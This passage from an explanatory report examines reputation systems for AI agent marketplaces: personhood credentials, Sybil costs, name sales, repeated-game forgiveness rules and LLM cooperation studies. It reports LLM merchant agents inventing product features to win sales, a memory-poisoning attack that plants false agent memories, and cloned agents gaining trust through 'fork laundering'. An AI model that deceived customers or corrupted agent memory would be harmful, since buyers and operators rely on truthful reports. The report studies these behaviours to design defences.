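In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of Moltbook posts between June and September, compared with 6 per cent for the ten most active in the early weeks. One account averaged 410 posts a day, although the published limit of one post every 30 minutes allows only 48. Exame could not establish whether the account was exempt. To limit effectively how much one owner can post, a site has to restrict both the number of accounts per owner and the number of posts per account.

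### One identifier for life

A cap per person requires a way to tell whether two owners are really two people. Friedman and Resnick's proposal, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, does this without revealing which identifier belongs to whom. It uses a blind signature, a method of signing something without seeing it:

1. The user's software creates a new cryptographic key for a particular community and scrambles it.
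2. The user proves their identity to an intermediary. The intermediary checks that it has never signed a key for this person in this community, and signs the scrambled key.
3. The software removes the scrambling, which leaves a valid signature on the original key.

The intermediary knows that the person has joined the community but not under which identifier. The community knows the identifier but not the person.

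An entry fee makes identifiers more expensive for everyone. Under Friedman and Resnick's proposal, a person's first identifier can be free, but they can't get a second even by paying. A community can therefore treat newcomers as well as it treats established members and still deter cheating, without excluding the poor as a high fee would.

The disadvantage is that an honest person who loses their key, or gets a bad record through a misunderstanding, can't start again with a second identifier either.

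### Pseudonym parties

*An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) proposed a way to count people without asking who they are. On one day each year, local groups would hold parties and give a certificate to everyone who came. Each guest would also get a hand stamp that took a few days to wear off, so nobody could collect a second certificate at another party.

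Douceur's tests of computers fail when some participants have far more resources than others, or when they can take the tests one after another. Pseudonym parties avoid both problems because everybody has exactly one body and the parties take place at about the same time.

The certificate is a piece of paper with a login name and password for a server that the party's organisers run. When its holder wants to join a website, the site sends them to this server to log in, and the server sends them back to the one account they may have there. The holder can join any number of sites this way. The sites can't tell which of their accounts belong to the same person, even if they compare records, but the server can. Users therefore have to trust the organisers to keep those links secret.

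A ban lasts only until the next party, which gives honest people a fresh start but weakens deterrence towards the end of the year. An agent that does ten jobs a day at a profit of $2 each needs 40 days to earn $800 honestly, so an $800 fraud is more profitable than honest work if the agent's owner is due a new certificate in less than 40 days.

Ford and Strauss expected the cost per person to be similar to that of an election. They cited a UN study that put election costs at $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries and $4 to $8 in stable countries with less experience of elections.

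### Personhood credentials

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a credential that shows its holder is a distinct person without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder can use it on many services, with a different pseudonym on each, and neither the services nor the issuer should be able to link the pseudonyms.

One way to build such a system works as follows:

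1. **Issue.** The applicant's phone creates a secret number. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by examining a passport or meeting them, and signs the secret without seeing it.
2. **Proof.** When the holder joins a service, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation that convinces the service that the phone has a validly signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.
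3. **Pseudonym.** The phone also puts the secret and the service's name through a hash function. The result is the holder's pseudonym on that service, and the proof shows that the phone calculated it correctly.

Suppose the owner of a fraudulent translation agent joins a marketplace this way. If the marketplace bans the owner's pseudonym, the owner can't return with the same credential, because the same secret and service name always produce the same pseudonym. A second marketplace has a different name, so the owner gets a different pseudonym there. The two marketplaces then can't warn each other about the fraud, as with the separate identifiers that an OpenID provider can issue.

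This removes the server that can link all of a person's accounts in a pseudonym party. Unlike in Friedman and Resnick's scheme, the holder also doesn't need to go back to an intermediary for each new community.

A service that allows ten agents per person can register all ten under one pseudonym, which lets it ban them together and count their ratings as one person's opinion. Or it can let the phone add a number from 1 to 10 to the calculation, which produces ten pseudonyms that nobody can connect. The second option gives the owner more privacy, but a cheat who loses one pseudonym can keep using the other nine.

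### The price of an attack under a cap

Without a cap, an attacker can open 1,000 agent accounts for almost nothing. If each person may have ten accounts, the attacker needs 100 credentials. Renting them at an illustrative $20 each would cost $2,000, or $2 per agent.

How much this helps depends on what the attacker can earn from each account. A careless translation brings in an extra $8, so an agent recovers its $2 share of the credential's rental with its first fraud. Even if the marketplace bans all ten agents on a credential after one complaint, they may already have cheated ten customers and made $80 from a $20 rental.

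Fake ratings are less profitable, so the cap is more effective against them. In the earlier ERC-8004 example, the 300 top ratings that raised an agent's average from 80 to 90 cost 81 cents. If each person can rate through ten accounts, the attacker also needs 30 credentials, which cost $600. If the register counts only one rating per person, the attacker needs 300, which cost $6,000.

An attacker can spread these costs by using each rented credential on several services. The same 100 credentials allow 1,000 agents on every service that accepts them, so with 20 services the cost falls to 10 cents per agent. None of the services can detect activity on the others.

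On Moltbook, a cap of ten accounts per person would have limited 17,000 people to 170,000 accounts. Reaching 1.5 million accounts would have required 150,000 credentials, which would have cost $3 million to rent at the same price. The price would probably have risen long before anybody rented that many.

### Rented and stolen credentials

Separate pseudonyms make it less risky to rent out a credential, because a ban from a translation marketplace doesn't affect the holder's accounts elsewhere. A service for people could make renting harder by asking the holder to appear on camera from time to time, but that is impractical for an agent meant to work while its owner is asleep. Owners also have to let their own agents use their credentials, so a service can't easily distinguish an owner's agent from a renter's.

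Theft creates a different problem, because an honest victim needs a replacement credential, but a replacement with a new secret produces new pseudonyms everywhere and removes any bans. A cheat could therefore escape a bad record by reporting the credential stolen. An issuer could allow only one replacement a year, but someone whose credential really was stolen twice in a year would then be locked out for months.

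### People without access and the issuer's power

Ford and Strauss objected to relying on credit cards, phone numbers, home addresses or citizenship, because some people have several of these and others have none. Their parties would admit anybody who came, but people who are ill, working or far from a party might still be unable to attend. They suggested that services keep admitting users without certificates under restrictions, such as a waiting period or no right to vote. These restrictions are a form of newcomer dues, and they would continue to apply to people who couldn't get a certificate.

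Issuers can also abuse their position by refusing people they dislike, or by issuing extra credentials to themselves and selling them. Extra credentials are hard to detect because a good credential reveals nothing about its holder. Ford and Strauss wanted groups of organisers to check one another's procedures, much as election authorities do.

Having several independent issuers would make it harder for any one issuer to exclude people. But a person could then get a credential from each, so with five issuers a cap of ten agents per person would become fifty. Adler and co-authors accept that a person may hold several credentials in such a system, as long as the number stays limited.

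### Firms with thousands of agents

Under a cap of ten agents per person, a translation company that runs 5,000 agents would need the credentials of 500 people. If it used its employees' credentials, any ban for the company's misconduct would apply to them personally, and the company would lose permission to run ten agents each time an employee left.

Such a company would do better with a credential that names it as the principal. Customers would know that all 5,000 agents belonged to one firm, and a marketplace could let the firm run as many as it liked while counting their votes and ratings as one. The cap per person would then apply only to agents whose owners want to stay anonymous. A fraudster could still try to get around the cap by registering companies, so the marketplace would have to make sure that a new company cost at least as much as the credentials it replaced.

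## The argument that language-model agents cannot carry a reputation

Credentials and limits on accounts can tie an agent to a person or company, but they don't stop the software behind the name from changing. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that this makes reputation unsuitable for agents built on language models. In their view, such an agent is a collection of replaceable parts, and a rating attached to its name neither predicts what it will do next nor corrects its behaviour. They based the argument on theory and other researchers' findings, and ran no experiments of their own.

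### Eight conditions and an overnight change

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop in which someone's record determines how much business they get, which gives them a reason to improve. They list eight conditions that this loop needs.

Suppose the Finnish translation agent has completed 500 jobs without a complaint, and its owner then replaces the model with a cheaper one but keeps the name. Hu and colleagues apply their conditions mainly to the agent, but the owner may meet some that the software doesn't.

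| Condition | What it requires | The software after the change | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Whoever earned the ratings is still there | Only the name is | Met |
| Behavioural continuity | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Unknown until someone tests the new model | Partly met, if the owner still checks its models as carefully |
| Repeated dealings | The same parties expect to deal again | Fails for the old model | Met if the owner means to stay |
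| Memory | Both sides remember what happened | Customers have the ratings, but the agent may have lost its notes | Met |
| Observability | Others can find out how the party behaved | They see the ratings but not the change | They don't see the owner's decision |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad reputation hurts enough to change behaviour | Fails unless the owner builds in a response | Met, because the owner loses business |
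| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Fails | Depends on fees, dues and credentials |
| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Fails unless other agents receive the news | Met if other owners follow the market |

Changing the model mainly makes the record less useful for predicting future work, because the old model did the 500 jobs. The owner still has a reason to make sure the new model works well, since complaints will drive customers away.

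Forecasting also requires fewer conditions than the whole loop. If the owner had left the software unchanged, the agent's record would still help predict its behavior, even if the agent remembered nothing and didn't respond to punishment.

### Parts, personas, memory and copies

Hu and colleagues give four reasons why agents fail these conditions. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory, a set of tools and the software that connects them, and its owner can replace any of these separately. Products that share a model may therefore behave quite differently because of their configuration. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of agents in which most products used one of three model families.

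An agent's persona, the character it presents, is also easy to change. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times as toxic. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that keeping a persona's description in the model's context is not enough to preserve the persona, which also depends on the surrounding software and the conversation history.

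Hu and colleagues rely most on *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) for evidence that identity is unstable, citing its identifiability score of 0.0. That work measures identity from an agent's outputs, such as its answers to queries. But an agent that describes itself differently every time may still translate manuals equally well, so these findings don't show how fast a record of translations goes out of date.

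Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so any lesson from a bad rating has to go into the prompt or a separate memory, which the owner can erase. Attackers can also corrupt the memory. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories, with a success rate of 98.2 per cent.

On this argument, punishing an agent serves none of the four purposes that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed. The threat of punishment cannot deter an agent that carries nothing from one session to the next. Retribution needs someone who can suffer, and reform needs someone who learns from experience. Removing the agent achieves little if an identical copy can start in seconds.

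Finally, copying an agent costs almost nothing. An outsider may even be able to imitate a trusted agent by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Hu and colleagues call this "fork laundering" when the modified copy gains trust by resembling the original.

Hu and colleagues overstate the mathematical results on free identities. They write that cooperation collapses when names are free, but in Friedman and Resnick's model newcomer dues preserve most of it. They conclude that no Sybil-proof reputation rule can exist for agents, but Cheng and Friedman's theorem covers only rules that treat all identifiers alike.

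### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states and recurrent memory gaps. The score belongs to one name, but different personality states may act under that name.

Legal scholars have described three ways to assign responsibility when a person with multiple personality states commits an offence. A court could judge each state separately, treat the states as symptoms of one person's illness, or hold the person responsible because all the states share a body. According to Hu and colleagues, courts have never settled on one approach. Another proposal bases responsibility on continuity of memory, character and body. Hu and colleagues argue that language-model agents lack continuity in all three, so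 assigning responsibility to them must be harder.

Holding an agent responsible after its model is replaced may be easier, in one respect, than holding a person with several personality states responsible for a crime. A court that punishes the whole person may punish a personality state that took no part in the offence. If a marketplace lowers an agent's rating for what its old model did, the loss falls on the owner, who chose both models.

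### The owner's reputation

An owner loses money when customers leave, whether or not its software stores the reason. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as capital, valued by the future business it will bring, and misconduct can destroy that capital even if the software cannot suffer.

Hu and colleagues accept that sanctions can reach the operators of today's commercial services, but they expect this to become less common. In a long chain of delegation, the person who takes the blame may have understood or controlled little of what happened. Some agents may have no principal at all, for instance if their owner abandoned them or another agent created them. Hu and colleagues believe the web is moving in this direction but don't estimate how many agents are already in either situation.

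They also consider the objection that companies have reputations without having bodies. They answer that a company's reputation ultimately affects people, since shareholders lose wealth, managers face prosecution and employees lose jobs. But an agent's reputation can affect its owner in the same way. Their answer therefore supports requiring agents to have an accountable principal, but does not rule out useful reputations for agents that have one.

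Firms also keep their names while their staff change. A translation bureau may replace every translator over ten years and still deserve its reputation, because somebody with a stake in the name chose the replacements. The comparison is weaker when an agent's owner changes its model overnight, which is like replacing the whole staff at once. A bureau usually replaces a few people at a time, so colleagues can catch a newcomer's mistakes.

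Hu and colleagues argue that better technology would solve only part of the problem. More stable personas wouldn't stop owners from replacing or copying models. Models that kept learning could remember a punishment, but their behaviour would keep changing, which would make old ratings less useful.

### Whether penalties change the software

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation* that reputation sustained cooperation among language-model agents in three simulated scenarios. Hu and colleagues object that an earlier version of this work kept the agents' identities and configurations stable and excluded attackers, so it did not test reputation under the conditions that make it difficult.

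*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a damaged reputation changes an agent's behaviour. Language models acted as merchants in a simulated marketplace, writing listings based on real products. Each merchant knew only some of a product's features and could invent others to attract buyers. The platform couldn't check the claims, but it lowered a merchant's rating when complaints rose clearly above the level an honest merchant would get by mistake, which reduced the merchant's sales.

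The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants invented. It worked when their software also added a short note after a fall in the rating. The note reminded the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, but did not mention honesty. If the software did not store this lesson, merchants began inventing features again once their ratings recovered. If it kept the lesson for the rest of the run, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. These reductions are relative to merchants that faced no penalty and received a neutral note at the same times.

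As Hu and colleagues would expect, the models didn't respond to lost sales on their own. But adding a short text and a stored reminder made the agents respond, so an agent can be sensitive to sanctions even if its model's weights never change. An owner who loses money from bad ratings has a reason to add the text and the reminder.

Yang and colleagues go further and interpret the result as self-interested honesty. That interpretation is less certain, because a version of the note that appeared every round made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording alone. The experiment also ran for only six rounds and used four older models.

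### Tying a record to a configuration

Hu and colleagues would rather control agents before and while they act. They propose cryptographically binding an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory, monitoring its actions against a declared specification, and automatically restricting or stopping it if it departs from the specification. They present this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

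Such controls work well for rules that software can check, like a $15 spending limit, but are less useful for judging quality. A monitor can easily confirm that a Finnish translation arrived on time, but not that it is good, so a customer would still want to know how the agent's earlier jobs turned out.

The proposed binding also allows for reputation, because a change to the configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's record. But deciding which changes should count is hard. An agent that keeps notes changes its memory with every job, so if every change counted, its record would never cover more than one job. Resetting the record after every update would also give owners a reason to postpone useful updates or hide them.

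A marketplace could discount the old jobs instead. Suppose the translation agent's new model gets only six of its first ten jobs right. If the 500 old jobs count in full, the agent has 506 successes in 510 jobs, or 99 per cent. If each old job counts as a tenth of a job, the score is 56 out of 60, or 93 per cent. A reset gives 60 per cent, based on only ten jobs. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports it. The discount reduces the maturity but doesn't change the level until new results arrive.

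*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which earlier evidence would expire when an owner changes the model and the agent would have to prove itself again. Customers could test it with a task whose answer they already know, or rely on a signed report of a public test that others can repeat. Mittal describes the contribution as conceptual rather than experimental.

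These rules fail if an owner secretly changes the model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking an agent by replaying prompts and comparing the outputs. In its data, a substituted model passed the check at most about 2 per cent of the time. If the checks are independent, a substituted model would pass three of three at most about 8 times in a million.

The check requires reproducible outputs, but a language model may answer the same query differently each time. Under the proposal, an agent whose owner doesn't commit to reproducible outputs would drop to a lower level of trust. The replay can also show only that a new model is different, not whether it is worse.

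### Separate records for different kinds of work

A record can mislead even if the software never changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. The paper suggests replacing a single score with a set of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) develops a similar idea for agents that write and check software. Each job adds an entry listing the agent, task, type of check, result, date and any later dispute or penalty. The entry also ranks the check by how informative it was and how hard it would be to manipulate. An expert's review counts for more than automated tests, which count for more than an automated scan of the code.

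The system keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work and gives more weight to recent jobs and stronger checks. Other software uses the card to decide which agent gets a job, what data it may access, how large a deposit it must put up, and how closely someone should check its work.

In Chishti and colleagues' example, one agent has fixed errors in 500 programs with a success rate of 92 per cent. Another has done only 50 such jobs but has also completed 30 security audits, with a success rate of 85 per cent according to expert reviewers. A client needs an audit of a program that controls $10 million. The second agent is the better choice according to the cards, though a single score would probably rank the first higher.

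Dividing the record leaves less evidence on each card. A success rate of 85 per cent in 30 audits is compatible with a true rate between about 68 and 94 per cent, so the client can't be very confident in the second agent either.

The example is invented, and Chishti and colleagues report no test of the design, which they call a conceptual framework. The design also wouldn't reveal the translation agent's overnight change, because the entries they describe identify the agent but not its model. The entries could include the model's version, but this would divide the record even further.

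### Selling a good name

Judging an agent by its owner's reputation doesn't work if the owner has changed too. The translation agent's owner might sell the name, with its record of 500 good jobs, to somebody who runs different software. ERC-8004's register shows when an agent's token moves to another address, but it wouldn't show a sale of the company that holds the token.

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and clients cannot see when the name changes hands. Clients pay more to a firm with a good record because such firms do better work on average. A new owner will therefore pay for an established name, and a retiring owner has no further use for it. Tadelis showed that an active market for names always exists under these assumptions.

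A fraudster may be willing to pay more for an established name than an honest agent would. Suppose a new translation agent must do its first 50 jobs without profit. If an established name would let it earn a $2 profit on each of those jobs, an honest newcomer would pay up to $100 for one. A fraudster who can deliver 20 careless translations at $10 each before complaints ruin the name would pay up to $200, unless there is a cheaper way to get an established name.

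Other numbers could favour the honest buyer. But Tadelis proved that his model has no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. If clients believed that only good sellers bought good names, they would pay the owners of those names so well that bad sellers would want to buy them too.

A sale can still give the retiring owner a reason to work well until the end. Without a buyer, the owner gains $160 by doing its last 20 jobs carelessly. If it can sell an undamaged name for more than that, careful work pays better. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2002), the market for names gives old and young owners equally strong incentives to work hard. But abler sellers still cannot outbid less able ones for a name. In the translation example, only the fraudster would pay more than $160, so the sale protects the retiring owner's last customers but harms the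 fraudster's first ones.

These incentives may depend on keeping sales secret. According to the working paper for *The Market for Reputations*, the market can collapse if clients learn about changes of ownership, and some owners then lose their reason to make an effort. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) found other equilibria in which clients see the sale but still trust the name, and competent firms can set themselves apart. Filipovich (2000) found that selling names didn't improve outcomes, and could make them worse, in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers.

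These results are all theoretical, but data from plumbing firms support a related prediction, that owners try to escape bad records. McDevitt (2010), in *Names and Reputations*, found that a firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean was 133 per cent more likely to change its name than the average firm. The finding doesn't show who buys good names.

A marketplace for agents has good reason to disclose when an agent's name is sold. The new owner may also change the software, and then the old model's results and the old owner's care are weak evidence of how the next job will go. The marketplace could discount the record after a sale, as it might after a change of model, but this would lower the price of the name and weaken the retiring owner's incentive to finish well. To restore that incentive, the marketplace could hold a deposit until customers have had time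 to complain about the last jobs.

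## Cooperation after mistakes: repeated games and shared judgements

A deposit can compensate a customer for a bad job, but the customer still has to decide whether to hire the same agent again. Leaving ends a good partnership if the agent failed by accident, while forgiving an agent that cheated encourages it to cheat again. Game theorists study this choice using the game from Friedman and Resnick's model, the prisoner's dilemma, but with the same two players meeting repeatedly.

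Suppose the publisher's agent now sends the Finnish translation agent one chapter a week. The translation agent cooperates by translating carefully, and the publisher's agent cooperates by paying in full. Either can defect instead. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

### How one mistake becomes a feud

A player who follows "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players cooperate forever if nothing goes wrong. But suppose a software fault garbles the translation in week 1:

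| Week | Translation agent | Publisher's agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 2 | Cooperates, as the publisher did | Defects, as the translator did | 0 and 5 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 and 5 |

Each retaliation provokes another, and both agents now average 2.5 a week instead of 3.

The feud lasts until one of the agents makes another mistake. If the agent whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects instead, both then defect every week, each copying the other, until a further mistake restarts the feud.

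In the long run, the two agents spend half their time feuding, a quarter in full cooperation and a quarter in full defection, because every spell of full cooperation or full defection ends in a feud, and all spells last equally long on average. The average payoff is therefore ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, the same as if each agent tossed a coin every week to decide whether to cooperate.

Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because the feuds then last longer too. It does help in a short relationship. If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, two agents have a 96 per cent chance of getting through 20 weeks without a mistake.

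### Three ways to end the feud

**Generous tit for tat** forgives each defection with a fixed probability, q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes cheating more attractive. A player who cheats once gains 2, because it earns 5 instead of 3. In the next round its partner retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the cheat then earns 0 instead of 3. Cheating brings no net gain as long as

3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

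so q can be at most 1/3. A player who defects every time earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which stays at or below 3 as long as q is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is stricter, so it is the one that counts.

If both agents forgive one defection in three, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average. If one move in a hundred is a mistake, each agent earns about 2.97 a week. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a test opponent that forgives only 10 per cent of defections. Two players like that would retaliate nine times on average after each mistake.

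A generous player forgives at random, so it treats a real defection the same as a move it misread as one. The disadvantage is that a partner who always defects earns 2.33 a week against a generous player, who earns only 0.67. The same partner would earn about 1 against an ordinary tit-for-tat player.

The limit also falls if the relationship may end. If each week has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, q can be at most about 26 per cent. If that chance is above one third, even certain retaliation doesn't deter cheating.

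**Contrite tit for tat** tracks which player is in the wrong. A player that defects without good reason falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A player defects only if it is in good standing and its partner isn't. After the garbled chapter, the translation agent is in bad standing, so in week 2 it cooperates and accepts the publisher's retaliation. The publisher had good reason to defect, so it stays in good standing, and in week 3 both cooperate again. A partner that always defects gains only in the first week.

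This works only if both agents agree on what happened. Suppose the translation was fine but the publisher's agent misread the file. It defects and considers this justified, while the translation agent sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates a week later. The publisher's agent sees no reason for that retaliation, so it retaliates in turn, and the feud resumes.

**Win-stay, lose-shift** tells a player to repeat its last move if it earned 3 or 5 and to switch if it earned 0 or 1. The translation agent earns 5 from the mistake in week 1, so it defects again, while the publisher earns 0 and switches to defecting. Both earn 1 in week 2, so both switch, and they cooperate from week 3. They also recover from a misreading, after one retaliation followed by one week of mutual defection.

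However, this rule barely deters cheating at these payoffs. A cheat earns 5 one week and 1 the next, the same total as in two honest weeks, so cheating has the higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the relationship will end before the second week. A partner who always defects earns 5 and 1 alternately, an average of 3, while the other player averages 0.5. An agent following the rule also exploits partners who never retaliate. For example, a translation agent that accidentally overcharged such a customer would earn 5 and keep overcharging.

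### How people react to a first offence

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people play when moves can go wrong. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, each pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another. In most sessions, a computer reversed each move with a probability of 1 in 8. Participants learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

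Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8. When the benefit was 8, players who had cooperated so far kept cooperating after their partner's first defection in 66 per cent of cases. This figure was 77 per cent when errors were half as common and 42 per cent when there were none. Many participants said afterwards that they had taken the first defection for an error.

Players were less willing to return to cooperation once they had begun to punish. They did so in 32 per cent of the rounds where they could have, compared with 47 per cent at the lower error rate and 19 per cent without errors.

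Fudenberg and colleagues also estimated which strategies best explained the choices. When the benefit was 8 and the error rate 1 in 8, about 20 per cent of players used "tit for two tats", which means retaliating only after two defections in a row. Only 7 per cent used ordinary tit for tat, and 23 per cent always defected. None appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, although two players using it would have no reason to change under those conditions. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that people find it odd to start cooperating just after both sides have defected.

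These results seem fairly solid. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the study, and that attempt succeeded.

A partner can exploit tit for two tats by defecting every other round, which never triggers retaliation. In the translation example, this partner would average 4 a week and the lenient player 1.5. The estimated share of participants doing this was not significant, but software that searches for the best reply to a known strategy would find it quickly. Generous tit for tat is safer against such software because every defection carries a risk of immediate retaliation.

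### Judging agents by how they treat others

An agent can retaliate against a partner only if they meet again. When agents seldom meet twice, cooperation can instead rest on indirect reciprocity, in which third parties reward agents known to have cooperated with others.

Suppose agents can share results they have already computed. Sharing costs the giver c = 1 cent and saves the receiver b = 5 cents. In each period every agent gives once and receives once, always with a different partner, and agents help everyone except those they know to have refused others. An agent that always shares earns b − c, or 4 cents. An agent that always refuses gets help only from those who don't know its record. If the chance that a partner knows it is q, the refuser earns (1 − q)b. Sharing is more profitable when

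b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b.

Here at least one partner in five has to know the record, or four in five if sharing cost 4 cents. If an agent can take a new name for free after each refusal, no partner ever knows its record.

The simplest way to keep such records is image scoring, which raises an agent's score whenever it helps and lowers it whenever it refuses, no matter who asked. Suppose X refuses everybody, so Y refuses to help X. Y's score falls as if it had turned away an honest agent. Z then sees the low score and refuses to help Y, which lowers Z's score too. Y could have avoided this by helping X, but then X would lose nothing by refusing others. A marketplace makes the same mistake if it marks down the translation agent for declining a job from a publisher that never pays.

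*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites several studies which found that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable once agents make errors. Ohtsuki and Iwasa therefore searched for better rules. Each of their rules classes agents as good or bad and covers two decisions:

- **How to judge an agent that helps or refuses.** This can depend on what the agent did, on whether it was good or bad before, and on whether the other party was good or bad. That makes eight situations with two possible verdicts each.
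- **Whether to help.** This can depend on one's own reputation and the other party's, which makes four situations.

There are 2⁸ × 2⁴, or 4,096, such rules. Eight of them, known as the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable even with some errors. Under all eight, an agent gets a good reputation if it helps a good agent and a bad reputation if it refuses to help one. A good agent that refuses to help a bad agent stays good, so Y keeps its reputation when it turns X away. The eight rules differ only in the three remaining situations, all of which involve a bad recipient.

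### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone always agrees on who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that notes all behaviour and assigns reputations. If the authority misjudges an agent, everyone shares the wrong opinion.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) let each agent form its own opinions instead. A single misreading can then spread, even if every agent applies the same rule correctly. Suppose A wrongly believes that C is bad and refuses to help it. A considers this justified, but agents that saw the refusal and think C is good now think A is bad. If one of them, B, then refuses to help A, any agent that missed A's refusal still thinks A is good, and so thinks B is bad.

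Hilbe and colleagues simulated groups of 50 agents in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each observer saw 90 per cent of the interactions between others and misread 5 per cent of what it saw. Agents could follow one of the eight rules, help everybody or refuse everybody, and they tended to copy whoever had a higher payoff. The table shows the verdicts on which the rules differ and, for each rule, the share of time that agents followed it or refused everybody.

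| Rule | Good agent helps a bad one | Bad agent helps a bad one | Bad agent refuses a bad one | Followed the rule | Refused everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% | 66% |
| L2, "consistent standing" | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% | 11% |
| L3, "simple standing" | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% | 99.5% |
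| L6, "stern judging" | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% | 100% |
| L7, "staying" | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% | 70% |
| L8, "judging" | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% | 50% |

Under L3 to L6, a bad agent can regain a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. Agents that never help anyone constantly refuse each other, so in a mixed group the followers of these rules judged them good 31 to 50 per cent of the time. Under L8, all agents eventually judge each other bad, so nobody helps even when everyone follows the rule.

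L1 and L7 go through cycles. Agents that help everybody gradually replace those that follow the rule, and then agents that refuse everybody exploit the helpers.

Only consistent standing usually prevailed, and even then agents rarely cooperated more than 65 per cent of the time. A group that follows consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors can happen before it has recovered.

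Defences against Sybil attacks can also cause disagreement. A rating from each buyer's own viewpoint, like Anduin's, is harder to forge than one public score. But two buyers can then rate the same agent differently, so one may think a refusal was justified while the other does not.

### Bringing opinions closer together

One possible repair is to replace "good" and "bad" with a graded score. Suppose an observer misreads an action and lowers an agent's score from 1 to 0.9. The observer will then help that agent slightly less instead of refusing outright, so other observers will have less reason to lower the observer's own score.

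*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds a drawback to this gentler reaction. If scores respond weakly to what an agent does, or help responds weakly to scores, a cheat loses less, so cooperation must bring larger benefits relative to its cost to remain stable. In this model, when observers miss some interactions, it mainly changes how quickly opinions settle, not whether cooperation lasts.

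Random forgiveness is harder to use here than between two agents. If each observer decides separately whether to overlook a refusal, some will forgive the agent and others won't, which creates the kind of disagreement that harms these rules. Observers could avoid this by basing the decision on one public random number, much like the signal veterans use to decide when to defect against newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

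Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail when information is private may sustain full cooperation if agents share and discuss what they know. But the shared reports have to be reliable. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier studies in which players could spread false information about themselves or others. Players tended to ignore outside information when it became unreliable.

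### Whether language models forgive

Language models don't necessarily follow any of these rules. They choose each move based on a description of the game and the moves so far. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection.

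This is weak evidence that GPT-4 bore a grudge, because a player earns most by always defecting when the number of rounds is fixed and the opponent never retaliates. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance what its opponent would do, it defected in every round. When they told it that its opponent sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and several generations of models have followed it.

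Other early models behaved differently. According to *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people had in earlier experiments. In the five-round games of *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time, but a fair player and one told to be selfish cooperated less than 20 per cent of the time. Fair and selfish players alike seldom went back to cooperating after a round in which both sides had defected.

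### Longer histories and less cooperation

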